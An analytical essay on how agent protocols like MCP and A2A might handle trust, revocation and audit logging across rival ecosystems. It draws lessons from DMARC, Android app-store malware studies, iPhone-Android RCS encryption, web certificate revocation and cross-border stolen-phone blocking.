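Signed Agent Cards in A2A have the same weakness that DKIM had before DMARC. Signing is optional, so a client that receives an unsigned card can't tell whether the provider never signs its cards or somebody removed the signature. DMARC dealt with this by letting domain owners publish what receivers should expect. An optional protection in an agent protocol would be much more useful if adopters could also declare that they always use it, somewhere others can check.

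The bulk-sender rules also suggest that companies will do the minimum that a gatekeeper requires. Google and Yahoo required a policy but accepted "none", so many domain owners published "none" and went no further. If the main agent products rejected MCP servers without authentication but accepted any kind, many developers would probably add a fixed key and stop. A rule that required a specific protection, such as a login that shows the user what she is approving, would take more work to meet but would be harder to satisfy with a token measure.

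Mailing lists are email's closest equivalent to gateways between agent ecosystems. A list that changes a message breaks its signature, just as a gateway does when it rewrites a signed mandate, and the usual workaround leaves the recipient to trust the list about who wrote the message. Ten years of work on this problem produced no widely used solution, even though email's content is much simpler than what agents exchange.

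Email had an advantage that agents may lack, because its identity system never split. Chinese, Russian and American domains all publish their records in the same DNS, so Gmail can check a message from QQ without trusting a Chinese identity issuer. But China's agent identity codes are useful abroad only to operators who trust the Chinese issuer.

No company has Gmail's leverage over both agent ecosystems, either. A business in Shanghai that sends bulk mail to Gmail users has to meet Google's rules, because Google controls the only way into their inboxes. American companies could refuse to connect to a Chinese booking agent, but this would put pressure on its operator only if the operator wanted their customers.

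## What happened to safety services when smartphone ecosystems diverged?

Android phones sold in China run much of the same open-source code as Android phones elsewhere but lack most of Google's safety services. In 2017, malware made up a much larger share of the apps in Chinese stores than in Google's store, although the best Chinese store came fairly close to Google's level. Messages between two iPhones or two Android phones were encrypted, but messages between an iPhone and an Android phone were not until 2026, when Apple and Google began using a shared encryption standard.

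### Which protections are in Android's open code?

Google publishes Android's core as open-source code, which any company can copy, change and put on its phones. Much of Android's security is in this code, so phone makers get it without needing Google's approval. The code keeps each app's files away from other apps, requires the user's permission before an app uses the camera or reads contacts, and rejects an update unless the app's original developer signed it.

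Other protections come with Google's closed-source software. Many popular apps depend on Google Play Services, which the Android Open Source Project's *Integrating proprietary components* lists as not open source. A phone maker that wants to preinstall Google's apps has to sign a licence and have its phones certified. Google (2017) described hundreds of tests that check, among other things, whether a phone follows Android's security and permissions model.

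Certified Android phones include Google Play Protect, which scans apps for malware, including apps from other stores. According to Google's *Play Protect 认证 Android 装置*, these phones must also have recent security updates, no preinstalled malware, and a service for finding a lost or stolen phone.

Google also offers integrity checks. When someone opens a banking app, the app can use Google's software to check whether the phone and the app are genuine. Google returns a verdict, the app passes it to the bank's server, and the bank decides whether to continue. According to *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025), the verdict can confirm that nobody has modified the app, that the phone is certified, and that Google Play installed the app. If a phone lacks Google's services, the bank has to refuse the customer or do without the check.

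A failed check doesn't prove that a phone is unsafe. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, isn't certified, but many security specialists consider phones running it harder to break into than ordinary Android phones.

Updates also depend partly on the licence. Google publishes security fixes in the open code, but someone has to adapt them to each phone model and send them out. Bayton (2024), an Android specialist, notes that Google's licence terms include commitments to update the system.

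Google can enforce all this because phone makers want its apps. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility definition for Android 13 lists the requirements a device must meet to count as compatible. A company can use the open code without meeting those requirements, but it can't have the Play Store, because only certified devices are eligible for Google's apps, according to Google's *Check & fix Play Protect certification status*. Outside China, few companies could sell many phones without that store. In China, Bayton writes, there is no certification, and makers use only the open code.

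### Malware in Chinese app stores

China has restricted Google's services since late 2010, so phone makers, internet companies and specialist firms run their own app stores there. *Beyond Google Play* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared 16 of these stores with Google Play, using details of about 6.3 million apps collected in August 2017 and the program files for 4.5 million of them.

The researchers submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 60 antivirus programs. They counted an app as malware if at least ten of the programs flagged it. About eight months later, they checked whether the flagged apps were still available.

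| Store | Apps flagged as malware | Flagged apps gone after eight months | Downloads (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 2.09% | 84% | 193 |
| Huawei | 4.71% | 26.92% | 83 |
| Xiaomi | 9.12% | 32.50% | Not reported |
| Tencent | 11.16% | 8.75% | 82 |
| Baidu | 12.24% | 23.99% | 94 |
| 360 Market | 12.35% | 43% | 50 |
| OPPO | 16.43% | Not measured | 57 |
| PC Online | 24.01% | 0.01% | 0.2 |

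(The paper's text gives 34.51% as the best removal rate in China, which conflicts with its own figure of 43% for 360 Market. Even 43% is only about half of Google's rate.)

Apps removed from one ecosystem often remained available in the other. Wang and colleagues found 11,623 apps, also carried by at least one Chinese store, that had disappeared from Google Play after being flagged. In April 2018, over 70% of them were still available in at least one Chinese store. Developers may have withdrawn some of the apps from Google Play themselves.

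The malware rates measure the share of apps rather than downloads. PC Online's 24% rate affected few people because the store accounted for less than a thousandth of all downloads in the study. Much of what antivirus programs flag is aggressive advertising rather than theft or spying, and two families associated with advertising made up about 44% of the malware in Google Play.

Huawei's ranking also depends heavily on how many antivirus warnings an app needs to count as malware. If one is enough, Huawei's store has the highest malware rate of all, at 57.48%. With a threshold of 20, its rate falls to 0.57%, close to Google's 0.32%. Google Play has the lowest rate at every threshold.

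Wang and colleagues' figures don't quite support their claim that Google Play outperformed the Chinese stores in every dimension they studied. Fake apps made up 0.03% of Google Play and 0.60% of an average store, but the researchers found none in Xiaomi's store or in a smaller one called App China. Copied apps were common everywhere. By one measure, 17.82% of Google Play's apps were clones, and four Chinese stores had lower rates.

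Later research supports the finding that Google's store is safer than its alternatives, but it doesn't focus on China. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge studied 12 million devices using a security company's records from 2019. Google Play accounted for 87% of installations but only 67% of unwanted ones. Other stores supplied about 6% of apps but more than 10% of the unwanted ones. No later study seems to have repeated the Chinese comparison on a similar scale, so there is no good evidence on how Chinese stores compare with Google Play today.

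### Pinduoduo

Pinduoduo is a Chinese shopping app with hundreds of millions of users. In late February 2023, the Chinese security firm Dark Navy described an unnamed popular app that used flaws in Android to get around the limits on what apps may do. Other researchers soon identified it as Pinduoduo, and the company released a version without the exploit code in early March.

Google suspended Pinduoduo's app from Google Play on March 21. The harmful versions had come from outside Google Play, so Google also set Play Protect to block them and to warn people who had already installed them. The security company Kaspersky confirmed that some versions contained malicious code. Pinduoduo denied that its app was malicious.

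Most of the people at risk were in China, where phones generally don't have Play Protect, so Google's warning didn't reach them. Some of the flaws were in phone makers' own changes to Android, so Google couldn't fix them in the shared code. China's industry ministry regularly publishes lists of apps that violate users' privacy, but CNN reported in April that Pinduoduo had not appeared on any of them.

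Google didn't do especially well either. It acted three weeks after Dark Navy's report, and there is no sign that its scanner, Play Protect, had found the problem first. Play Protect was useful mainly because it could warn a very large number of phones once someone else had found the problem.

### Chinese replacements

Chinese companies and regulators have since replaced many of the missing services, and some replacements already existed when Wang and colleagues did their study. Fourteen of the 16 Chinese stores said they vetted apps before publishing them, and several used human reviewers. Phone makers install their own malware scanners. Huawei's Safety Detect does much the same job as Google's integrity checks, but a bank that wants to check phones from several Chinese makers may need several such services.

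The state now provides some protections. In September 2023, the industry ministry began requiring new apps to register with the government, and since the end of March 2024 it has barred stores from offering unregistered ones. Registration makes it harder to publish a fake app anonymously, but it also makes censorship easier and doesn't involve testing what an app's code does.

These measures could have closed much of the gap that Wang and colleagues measured. The Pinduoduo case is a reason for doubt, because a well-known, registered company doesn't need anonymity to publish a harmful app. But that case involved only one app and came before the registration rule.

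### Huawei after 2019

In May 2019, the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which stopped Google from licensing its services for new Huawei phones. Little changed in China, where Huawei's phones already came without the Play Store. Outside China, new models such as the Mate 30 still used Android's open-source code but no longer came with Play Protect or Google's integrity checks.

This is the clearest case of a company losing safety services while keeping the same code. Huawei expanded its own store and services to more than 170 countries. Its store had the lowest malware rate of the Chinese stores in 2017. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of malware on Huawei phones outside China before and after the change, so it isn't clear how much protection customers lost.

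In October 2024, Huawei released HarmonyOS NEXT, which contains no Android code and can't run Android apps directly. Android malware therefore doesn't run on it either, and Huawei could redesign the permission system. For example, a user can share one photo with an app without giving it access to the whole album. But Huawei can no longer simply adopt Google's security fixes, and outside researchers need new tools to examine its apps.

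HarmonyOS has a similar division between open code and private services. Its base, OpenHarmony, is open source, but Huawei runs the app store and the integrity checks. Another company that builds a phone on OpenHarmony would have to supply its own store and checks.

### Encryption between iPhones and Android phones

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Apple's iMessage has had it since 2011, and Google Messages has had it between Android phones for years (Weber, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*). But when an iPhone user wrote to an Android user from the built-in app, the two phones had no encrypted format in common, so the message went as an ordinary SMS text, which phone companies can read.

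Rich Communication Services (RCS), the successor to SMS, is a standard from the GSMA, an association of mobile phone companies. Apple added RCS to the iPhone in September 2024, which improved photos and group chats but didn't bring end-to-end encryption. According to Pixel Envy's *iOS 18 Brings RCS to iPhones, Without End-to-End Encryption, Yet*, the RCS standard didn't include this encryption, and Apple didn't want to use Google's proprietary version.

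The GSMA filled this gap in March 2025 by adding end-to-end encryption to version 3.0 of the standard, using an open IETF protocol called Messaging Layer Security (MLS). Each device has its own secret key and a matching public one. The devices use these to agree on a shared key for the group, which they replace whenever someone joins or leaves. Servers relay messages but never hold the shared key. Because the protocol is public, Apple and Google can write separate apps that produce the same key.

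The GSMA expected RCS to be the first large messaging service with encryption that works between different companies' apps, according to Thurrott's *GSMA Announces E2EE for RCS with Apple’s Support*. Encryption also removed an existing protection, because phone companies can't check messages for spam if they can't read them. GSMA (2025) acknowledged that phones would need better spam detection of their own.

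### Who pressed Apple?

Google had campaigned publicly for Apple to adopt RCS, and Information Age's *Optus, Vodafone users miss out as Telstra launches RCS* (2026) also credits pressure from European regulators for Apple's decision. Apple may instead have been responding to China, whose industry ministry consulted in July 2023 on a rule that would require new 5G phones to support RCS. Apple announced its support that November. The blogger John Gruber, citing sources at Apple, wrote that the decision was all about China, according to 9to5Google's *Apple might be supporting RCS on the iPhone* (2024).

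The EU decided in February 2024 that its new competition rules wouldn't apply to iMessage. Apple had announced RCS support for iPhones three months earlier, when it still had reason to worry about those rules. The EU's decision is therefore weak evidence for the claim in Tom's Guide's *iPhones may be getting RCS support because of China* that Europe was unlikely to have caused Apple's change.

China's rule might explain why Apple adopted RCS, but not why Apple encrypted it. The draft's provisions on phones cover RCS support and testing but don't mention encryption. Apple said in 2023 that it wanted to work with the GSMA on encryption, and it later said it had helped lead that work, according to ETCentric's *End-to-End Encryption Bridges Gap Between iOS and Android*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also campaigned for encrypted RCS and welcomed the result as a promise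 both companies had kept (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*).

### What had shipped by late 2026

Encryption for RCS messages between iPhones and Android phones began to roll out on May 11, 2026, fourteen months after the GSMA published the standard for it. Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) says encryption is on by default, but only with supported phone companies. MacRumors' *iOS 26.5 Brings End-to-End Encryption to iPhone-Android RCS Messages* (2026) explains that both the sender's and the recipient's companies have to support it.

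All the major US phone companies supported encrypted RCS messaging between Android and iPhone by September, although Apple still labelled the feature a beta (Kellen, 2026, *How to Encrypt RCS Messages Between Android and iPhone*). Japan's three main companies also supported it that month (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内*). In Australia, Telstra planned to bring RCS to iPhones in December, but Optus and Vodafone had not committed to supporting RCS at all.

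Responsibility is also divided among several companies. Kellen observes that Apple and Google leave much of the work to phone companies. But Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *iOS 27.3 Beta* that when encrypted RCS appeared on Swisscom's network in a test version of Apple's software, Swisscom said it was up to the manufacturers whether and when to launch it.

If one phone in an RCS conversation can't use encryption, messages are sent unencrypted. In a group chat, the whole group loses end-to-end encryption if a single member has an unsupported phone or carrier. Users can tell whether a chat is encrypted only from a small lock icon. Daring Fireball's *iOS 26.5 Includes Beta Support for End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messaging* (2026) recommends assuming that RCS chats are not encrypted unless you check every time, which is sensible advice that most people won't follow.

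Smaller ecosystems still depend on the larger ones. GrapheneOS has built a test version of its own encrypted RCS app, which works with both Google Messages and iPhones. Sharma (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS just built its own RCS messaging app* that the first release will still need Google Play software, which GrapheneOS runs with restricted permissions. The developers hope to remove that dependence later for supported phone companies.

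### How much did the splits cause?

The split between Google and China directly caused the absence of Google's scanning, integrity checks and certification, but it explains much less of the difference in malware. All 16 Chinese stores operated in the same country without Google's services, yet their malware rates ranged from 4.71% to 24.01%. That range is about seven times the gap between Huawei's store and Google Play.

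Market structure probably explains part of that range. Huawei and Lenovo, which had the two lowest rates, sell phones under their own names and could lose customers if their stores were full of malware. Lenovo also accepted apps only from registered companies. But OPPO makes phones too, and its store had the second-highest rate in the table. With so many stores competing for apps, a developer rejected by one could also try another.

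Law affected app safety in both directions. Chinese restrictions kept Google's store out, but most Chinese stores required developers to prove copyright, which should have made fake apps harder to publish. User income may matter too, because cheaper phones often get fewer security updates, in China and elsewhere. Wang and colleagues didn't measure income or compare similar phones, so their study can't separate these causes from the loss of Google's services.

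Rivalry between Apple and Google, two companies in the same country, was enough to leave messages between iPhones and Android phones unprotected for years. No government forced them to keep their encryption separate. The lack of a shared standard was a real obstacle, but Apple also had a commercial reason not to remove it. In emails made public during Epic Games' lawsuit, Apple executives worried that offering iMessage on Android would make it easier for families to buy Android phones.

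### Open agent protocols without their platforms

MCP and A2A resemble Android's open code. A Chinese company can implement either protocol, including every check in the specification, without permission. But it doesn't get the protections that a platform owner provides separately, such as decisions about which MCP servers to list in Claude's directory. If Anthropic removed a harmful server from that directory, agents on a Chinese platform could keep using it, just as Chinese stores kept offering apps that were no longer on Google Play.

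The same applies in the other direction. A European company could follow China's published documents on agent identity, but the documents wouldn't give it a registration service that can suspend a dangerous agent. It would have to join the Chinese service or find an equivalent.

Apple and Google could close the gap in message encryption between their platforms by adding encryption to a shared standard, because software can encrypt a message by following fixed rules. But somebody has to keep checking apps and MCP servers for harmful behaviour, because attackers change their methods. A shared agent protocol could require these checks, though each ecosystem would still need people to do them and a reason to pay for them.

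## Does a stop signal work outside the ecosystem that issued it?

A stop signal works in another ecosystem only if companies there receive it and choose to act on it. Web browsers and mobile networks have had such signals for years, with disappointing results. In 2015, no major browser both checked every certificate for revocation and refused the ones it couldn't check. Only about one in six mobile networks shares data on stolen phones, and most phones stolen in London seem to end up abroad. Agent protocols provide ways to cancel tasks and revoke credentials, but an operator in another ecosystem can mostly decide whether to comply.

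### What the other ecosystem has to do

Suppose the traveller's agent malfunctions and starts buying tickets she never asked for, so its issuer in ecosystem A revokes its credential. The purchases stop only if the booking service in ecosystem B does all of the following:

1. It receives the revocation, either because A's issuer sends it or because B asks.
2. It recognizes the issuer's right to withdraw this credential. Otherwise, anyone could stop anyone else's agent.
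3. It checks before each purchase. A check at login would miss a revocation five minutes later.
4. It fails closed if it can't complete the check.

Failing closed is probably the hardest to accept, because B has to turn away honest customers whenever A's server is down. Browser makers faced the same problem with web certificates.

### How browsers check for revoked certificates

A website's owner may need to withdraw a certificate early, for example because somebody has stolen its private key. The owner asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, and browsers then have to find out. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) describes the two main ways they do so.

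The older method is a revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of the certificates an authority has revoked. The browser downloads the file and looks for the certificate's number. The median certificate in the study pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and the largest list was 76 megabytes.

The newer method is an online check called the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sends the authority a query about one certificate and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange usually takes less than a kilobyte of data and a quarter of a second, but the page has to wait for it. It also reveals to the authority which site the person is visiting.

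The certificate standard didn't specify what a browser should do if it asked whether a certificate had been revoked and got no answer. A browser that refused to load the page could lose users, as with SSL 3.0, and its reliability would depend on servers run by many other companies. Most browsers therefore loaded the page anyway. This made the check weakest when users needed it most, because an attacker who could misuse a stolen certificate might also be able to block the check.

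### What Liu and colleagues measured

Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 certificate setups. Internet Explorer 11 came closest to checking properly for revoked certificates. The mobile browsers they tested didn't check at all. Android's browsers asked websites for proof of a certificate's status, then accepted the certificate even when the proof showed that its issuer had revoked it.

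Google had tried to avoid slow checks by sending Chrome a list of revoked certificates in advance. The list was limited to 250 kilobytes, and over the study period it included only 41,105 of nearly 11.5 million revocations, less than 0.4%. Even among the thousand most popular domains, it covered 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

Website owners were no more careful than browser makers. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in common encryption software, could have exposed many sites' private keys. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found only about 13% of the owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so a month later. Owners could also avoid most of the delay through stapling, in which their servers fetch the authority's answer and pass it to the browser. Only about 3% of certificates were used only on servers that did this.

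Certificate owners argued that revoking was pointless because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers argued that checking was pointless because owners rarely revoked. Two agent ecosystems could easily get stuck in the same way, with issuers in ecosystem A not bothering to notify ecosystem B because B's services ignore the notices.

Browsers have changed since 2015 and now widely support revocation lists, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. But McPherrin (2026) still calls revocation unreliable in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, and says that many users of a compromised certificate remain at risk until it expires.

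### Why Let's Encrypt gave up online checks

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, scheduled the shutdown of its online status servers for August 6, 2025, and moved to publishing only lists of revoked certificates. Its main reason was privacy. It didn't keep records of who asked about which site, but a government could have forced it to start. Running the servers also took considerable resources every year.

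Engineers had tried to make online checks fail closed. A website owner could request a certificate marked "Must-Staple", which told browsers to refuse the site unless its server supplied, or "stapled", recent proof of the certificate's status. Few browsers supported the mark, and popular web servers handled stapling in ways that could take a site offline. Security researcher Scott Helme says owners also didn't want their sites to depend on a status server they didn't control.

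Let's Encrypt reassured people who used its certificates outside browsers that ending its online checks wouldn't break most software that relied on them, because most such software fails open, meaning it carries on as usual when a check is unavailable. This also shows how little protection the checks had provided, since the software would have carried on if an attacker had blocked them.

### Shorter lifetimes

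The web industry is now relying more on expiry dates, which a browser can read in the certificate without a message from anyone. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation works only if several parties act, while browsers already enforce expiry dates very reliably.

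| Date the certificate is issued | Longest lifetime allowed |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2026 (now in force) | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The final step reduces the maximum exposure by 88%. Let's Encrypt already issues 90-day certificates by default and plans to shorten them to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Since January 2026, it has also offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. These remain optional because many website owners haven't automated their renewals.

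Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the new limits on certificate lifetimes, none voted against and five abstained. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favor. The supporters included three Chinese authorities, iTrusChina, SHECA and TrustAsia, so companies on both sides of a political divide can agree on a maximum lifetime. But the authorities had a strong incentive to agree, because few customers will buy certificates that browsers reject.

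Even 47 days is a long time for a thief to hold a working certificate. Short lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails, but an issuer still needs revocation to disable a certificate the same day.

### Stolen phones abroad

Mobile networks share a stop signal across borders. When a customer reports a phone stolen, the network can block the phone's identifying number, called an IMEI, and add it to a shared list run by the GSMA. Other networks download the list, but under the GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026), each decides which phones to block.

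Many networks don't take part in the shared list. In an interview for Mobile News' *Fighting Back*, the GSMA's Jason Smith said that 134 of about 800 operators worldwide had joined, across 44 countries. Participation is strong in the Americas and Western Europe, with large gaps in Asia and Africa. It has grown slowly, since Chris Li had already counted more than 120 operators and 40 countries in a 2019 GSMA presentation. Some countries, including Pakistan, run national systems that aren't connected to the list.

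Networks that join don't necessarily block every stolen phone, either. Smith said some operators download the list selectively, so phones stolen in certain countries still work on their networks. An agent ecosystem could likewise accept revocations from friendly issuers and ignore the rest.

Many phones stolen in London end up abroad, beyond the list's reach. People reported about 80,000 smartphones stolen there in 2024, up from 64,000 the year before. The Metropolitan Police gave Apple and Google the numbers of around 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. Police concluded that about 75% of stolen phones go abroad, about 28% to Algeria and another 28% to China and Hong Kong, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the record of a British parliamentary hearing. One smuggling group sent up to 40,000 phones from the UK to China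 in 2024 and 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation*.

Blocking is probably one reason for the exports. In The New York Times' *London's phone theft epidemic is actually an industry*, Joss Wright, a cybersecurity researcher at Oxford, says that stolen British phones are easier to use in China because many networks there don't subscribe to the shared list. But the newest phones can sell for up to $5,000 in China, so thieves might export many of them even if British networks didn't block stolen phones. The London figures can't show how much blocking and resale prices each contribute to the exports.

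British police have asked Apple and Google since October 2023 to refuse cloud services to any phone reported stolen. Those services reach many countries where local networks don't block stolen phones. Neither company had agreed by a June 2025 hearing. In 2026, the head of the Metropolitan Police said he would ask the government to legislate if the industry didn't act. Apple has since agreed to share data on whether stolen phones reconnect, according to The Stratford Observer's *Police Push Tech Giants to Make Stolen Phones Worthless to Criminals*.

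Apple's Activation Lock is meant to prevent anyone but the owner from setting up a phone again, and it doesn't depend on foreign networks. In the UK, 91% of Apple's users have turned it on, yet police say criminals reset many stolen phones with illicit software and sell them overseas. A stop mechanism built into an agent would have a similar weakness if the agent's operator could change its software.

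### What agent protocols offer

The July 2026 version of MCP moved long-running jobs into an optional part of the protocol, the Tasks extension. When an agent calls a tool, the server can reply with a handle, which identifies a long-running job. The agent uses the handle to check on the job, update it or request that the server cancel it. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the server determines which calls become tasks, and it can create tasks only for agents whose software supports the extension.

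MCP's maintainers also removed the command that listed all of an agent's tasks, because a server without sessions couldn't safely limit the list to that agent's own tasks. The removal protects other people's tasks from strangers, but an agent that loses a task's handle, perhaps in a crash, has no standard way to find the task again and cancel it.

A2A's cancel request goes only to the booking agent, and it may fail. If the booking agent has delegated part of the work to a third agent, the traveller's agent has to rely on the booking agent to pass the cancellation on.

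China's documents apply stops to the agent's identity, which a registration service can suspend, reactivate or revoke. Suspension is useful when an issuer suspects a problem but isn't sure, because it is easier to reverse than revocation. The documents also call for mutual authentication, during which the booking service could check for a suspension.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology doesn't explain how other services learn that an agent has been suspended, how quickly they must respond, or what they should do if the registration service is unreachable. A suspension during a long interaction might therefore have no effect until the two agents next authenticate. The ministry also doesn't mention foreign issuers.

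American officials haven't settled these questions either. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They suggested an existing standard, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), as a possible way to revoke an agent's identity in several systems at once. But their first project covers agents inside businesses and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, a group that would normally include a booking agent from a rival ecosystem.

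### Sixty minutes or thirty days

Suppose the issuer in ecosystem A revokes a malfunctioning agent's credential 60 minutes before it expires. If a booking service in ecosystem B checks with that issuer before every purchase, the agent's next purchase fails. If the service checks only the credential's signature and expiry date, the agent can keep making purchases for up to 60 minutes.

The service may instead have exchanged A's credential for one of its own, much as a website keeps a visitor logged in. Suppose that its own credential lasts 30 days. A's revocation doesn't cancel it, because A didn't issue it. The time the agent has left is:

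*time left = lifetime of B's credential − time since B issued it*

If B issued its credential just before the revocation, the agent can keep operating for 30 days. A's issuer would expect it to stop within an hour, when A's own credential expires.

If B never checks for revocation, the agent could exchange A's credential in the last minute before it expires and get another 30 days, for a total of 30 days and one hour. If B also renews its own credentials without checking with A, there is no limit.

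The table shows how shorter lifetimes change the result. It assumes that B issues its credential just before A's revocation and refuses to renew it if the check fails.

| Lifetime of B's credential | What B checks before renewing it | Longest time the agent can go on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Whether A has revoked its credential | 30 days |
| 24 hours | Whether A has revoked its credential | 24 hours |
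| 60 minutes | Whether A has revoked its credential | 60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Whether A has revoked its credential | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Only whether A's credential has expired | Just under 65 minutes |
| Ends when A's credential ends | Nothing, because B doesn't renew it | 60 minutes |

The method in the last row needs the least cooperation. B copies the expiry time from A's credential and never lets its own credential last longer. B doesn't have to receive A's revocations or trust A's reasons for them, and the agent still stops within an hour.

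Software can do considerable damage in an hour. An agent that bought a $500 ticket every ten minutes would spend $3,000 in an hour and $2.16 million in 30 days. The traveller's bank would almost certainly block the payments long before then. But a bank can't stop an agent from deleting files or sending messages, so for those actions the credential's lifetime might be the only limit.

Short lifetimes also have drawbacks. A five-minute credential needs 8,640 renewals over 30 days. If A's status server is down for ten minutes and B fails closed, every agent that depends on the server loses access, including those that work properly.

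### The case against a universal stop

A universal stop, a signal that every ecosystem had to obey, would deal with the 30-day problem, but people could also misuse it. Gary Davis of Apple told the parliamentary hearing on phone theft that more than 1,000 people a month impersonate Apple's customers to get their data or delete their accounts, and that similar people might falsely report phones as stolen.

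The police had raised this concern with Vodafone, which blocks stolen phones in the UK. Vodafone said it saw no significant abuse and could unblock a phone if somebody did misuse the system. This is reassuring about phones, although it is one company's experience, reported secondhand. A false report about a phone normally affects one person, but a false revocation of a popular booking agent could leave thousands of customers halfway through a purchase, so a competitor or an extortionist would be much more tempted to attempt one.

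Suspension reduces the harm from mistakes if anyone wrongly suspended can get it lifted quickly. GSMA lets only the organization that flagged a phone remove the flag. This prevents a thief from clearing a stolen phone through another network, but it also means that an owner whose phone was wrongly blocked depends on whoever made the mistake to fix it. An agent's operator could depend on a registration service in a foreign country that works in another language and has little reason to hurry.

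Governments might also use revocation as a sanction. Some Russian organizations have already lost their web certificates because of sanctions. If ecosystem B had to obey every revocation from A, A's government could cut off B's access to agents that B considered harmless. B could check the reason for each revocation, but Liu and colleagues found that the vast majority of certificate revocations were issued without one.

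Each issuer could be allowed to stop only the agents it has registered. B would honor A's revocation of A's credentials, but A would have no power over agents registered in B. An operator that A had punished for political reasons could then apply to B's issuer, as Russian websites turned to their national certificate authority. But the operator of a dangerous agent could do the same, so B's issuer would need to investigate why A had revoked the first credential.

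B could also treat a foreign revocation as a temporary suspension while its own authorities decide whether to make it permanent. A malfunctioning agent would stop promptly, and A's government couldn't keep a harmless one out of B for long. This would work only if B's authorities reviewed cases quickly and A didn't flood them with revocations.

Browser makers also objected that failing closed would make status servers single points of failure and attractive targets for attack. Liu and colleagues replied that many servers around the world can hold copies of a signed list or answer, so a browser needn't reach the original server. That works well for certificates, where browsers could typically reuse an online answer for days, but a copy that old would be useless for stopping an agent whose credential lasts an hour. Copies for agents would have to expire within minutes, which would bring back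 much of the dependence on the issuer.

Online checks between ecosystems would also have the privacy problem that Let's Encrypt described. If every American business asked China's registration service about each Chinese agent it dealt with, the service would learn who was doing business with whom. Lists avoid this because a business can download the whole list without revealing which agent it is checking.

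But an outage doesn't have to stop everything. A booking service that can't reach A's issuer could still answer questions about flights and refuse only purchases, which are much harder to undo. Browsers couldn't compromise this way as easily, because they had to decide whether to trust a site before they knew what the user would do there.

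## Can an agent's actions be traced from one ecosystem into another?

An agent's actions can be only partly traced from one ecosystem into another. MCP now has standard fields that can link an agent's steps across different companies' systems, but neither MCP nor A2A requires companies to keep records that outsiders can check. China has made full traceability a goal but has not yet published its planned standard on auditing agents. Even where good records exist, data protection law can make it hard to send them abroad.

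### Three kinds of log

Developers use the word "logging" for three different things.

| Kind of log | What it contains | Who uses it | Value in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging messages | Notes such as "connection to database failed" | Developers fixing a fault | Low, since nobody has to keep them |
| Trace identifiers | A random number attached to every step of one request | Engineers who run the systems | Show which records belong together |
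| Tamper-evident records | Who did what, for whom and with whose permission, stored so that later changes show | Customers, banks, regulators and courts | High, if the records were accurate to begin with |

Accountability requires tamper-evident records. Suppose a traveller's bank statement shows $540 for a ticket that was supposed to cost at most $500. A debugging message might show that the booking software ran without errors, and a trace identifier could help an engineer find every step of the purchase. But to settle who was at fault, someone has to establish what limit the booking agent received and whether anyone approved the higher price. That requires a record the booking company couldn't have rewritten after the traveller complained.

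Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, a paper published by the foundation that hosts MCP, warn against mistaking trace identifiers for an audit log, although both seem to follow a request from start to finish. Companies usually keep only a sample of traces for a short time, and a trace mostly records the order and timing of steps. Nwodo and Garg recommend that each service write a separate, lasting record of every request and include the trace identifier in it, so that investigators can match records from different services. They also recommend that gateways record the requests they refuse, because those requests never reach the tool that would otherwise have recorded them.

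### What MCP changed in July 2026

MCP's own logging feature, which the July release deprecated, was for debugging. It let a server send the client messages at eight levels of severity, from "debug" to "emergency". The client had to ask for them in each request, and even then the server didn't have to send any. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) also forbids the messages from containing personal identifying information, so they couldn't have shown whose ticket an agent was buying.

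Kurtis Van Gent, an MCP contributor, proposed dropping the feature in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (2026), arguing that it duplicated mature tools and added work for everyone who built a client or server. He expected minimal security implications, which seems right given how little the messages could contain. New software SHOULD NOT use the feature, but it still works, and the maintainers cannot remove it before July 28, 2027.

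MCP's maintainers recommend that servers on the user's own computer use the ordinary error output that every program has. For structured records, they point to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for monitoring software. Both are outside the protocol, and the documentation for MCP's Python software kit states that "Nothing in-protocol replaces it".

The same release standardized the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. Some software kits already sent these identifiers, but according to the proposal behind the change, the link between records would break if another developer named the field slightly differently. With shared names, a company can follow a tool call from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever systems the server calls next. Cole has proposed reserving the same names in the protocol that connects code editors to coding agents, so a trace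 could also continue from one protocol to the other.

None of this requires anyone to trace an agent's actions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the identifiers MUST follow a standard format "when present", so a developer who omits them still complies. The July release therefore removed very little that an auditor could have used, and it added a helpful way to connect records if companies keep them.

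### China's traceability goal

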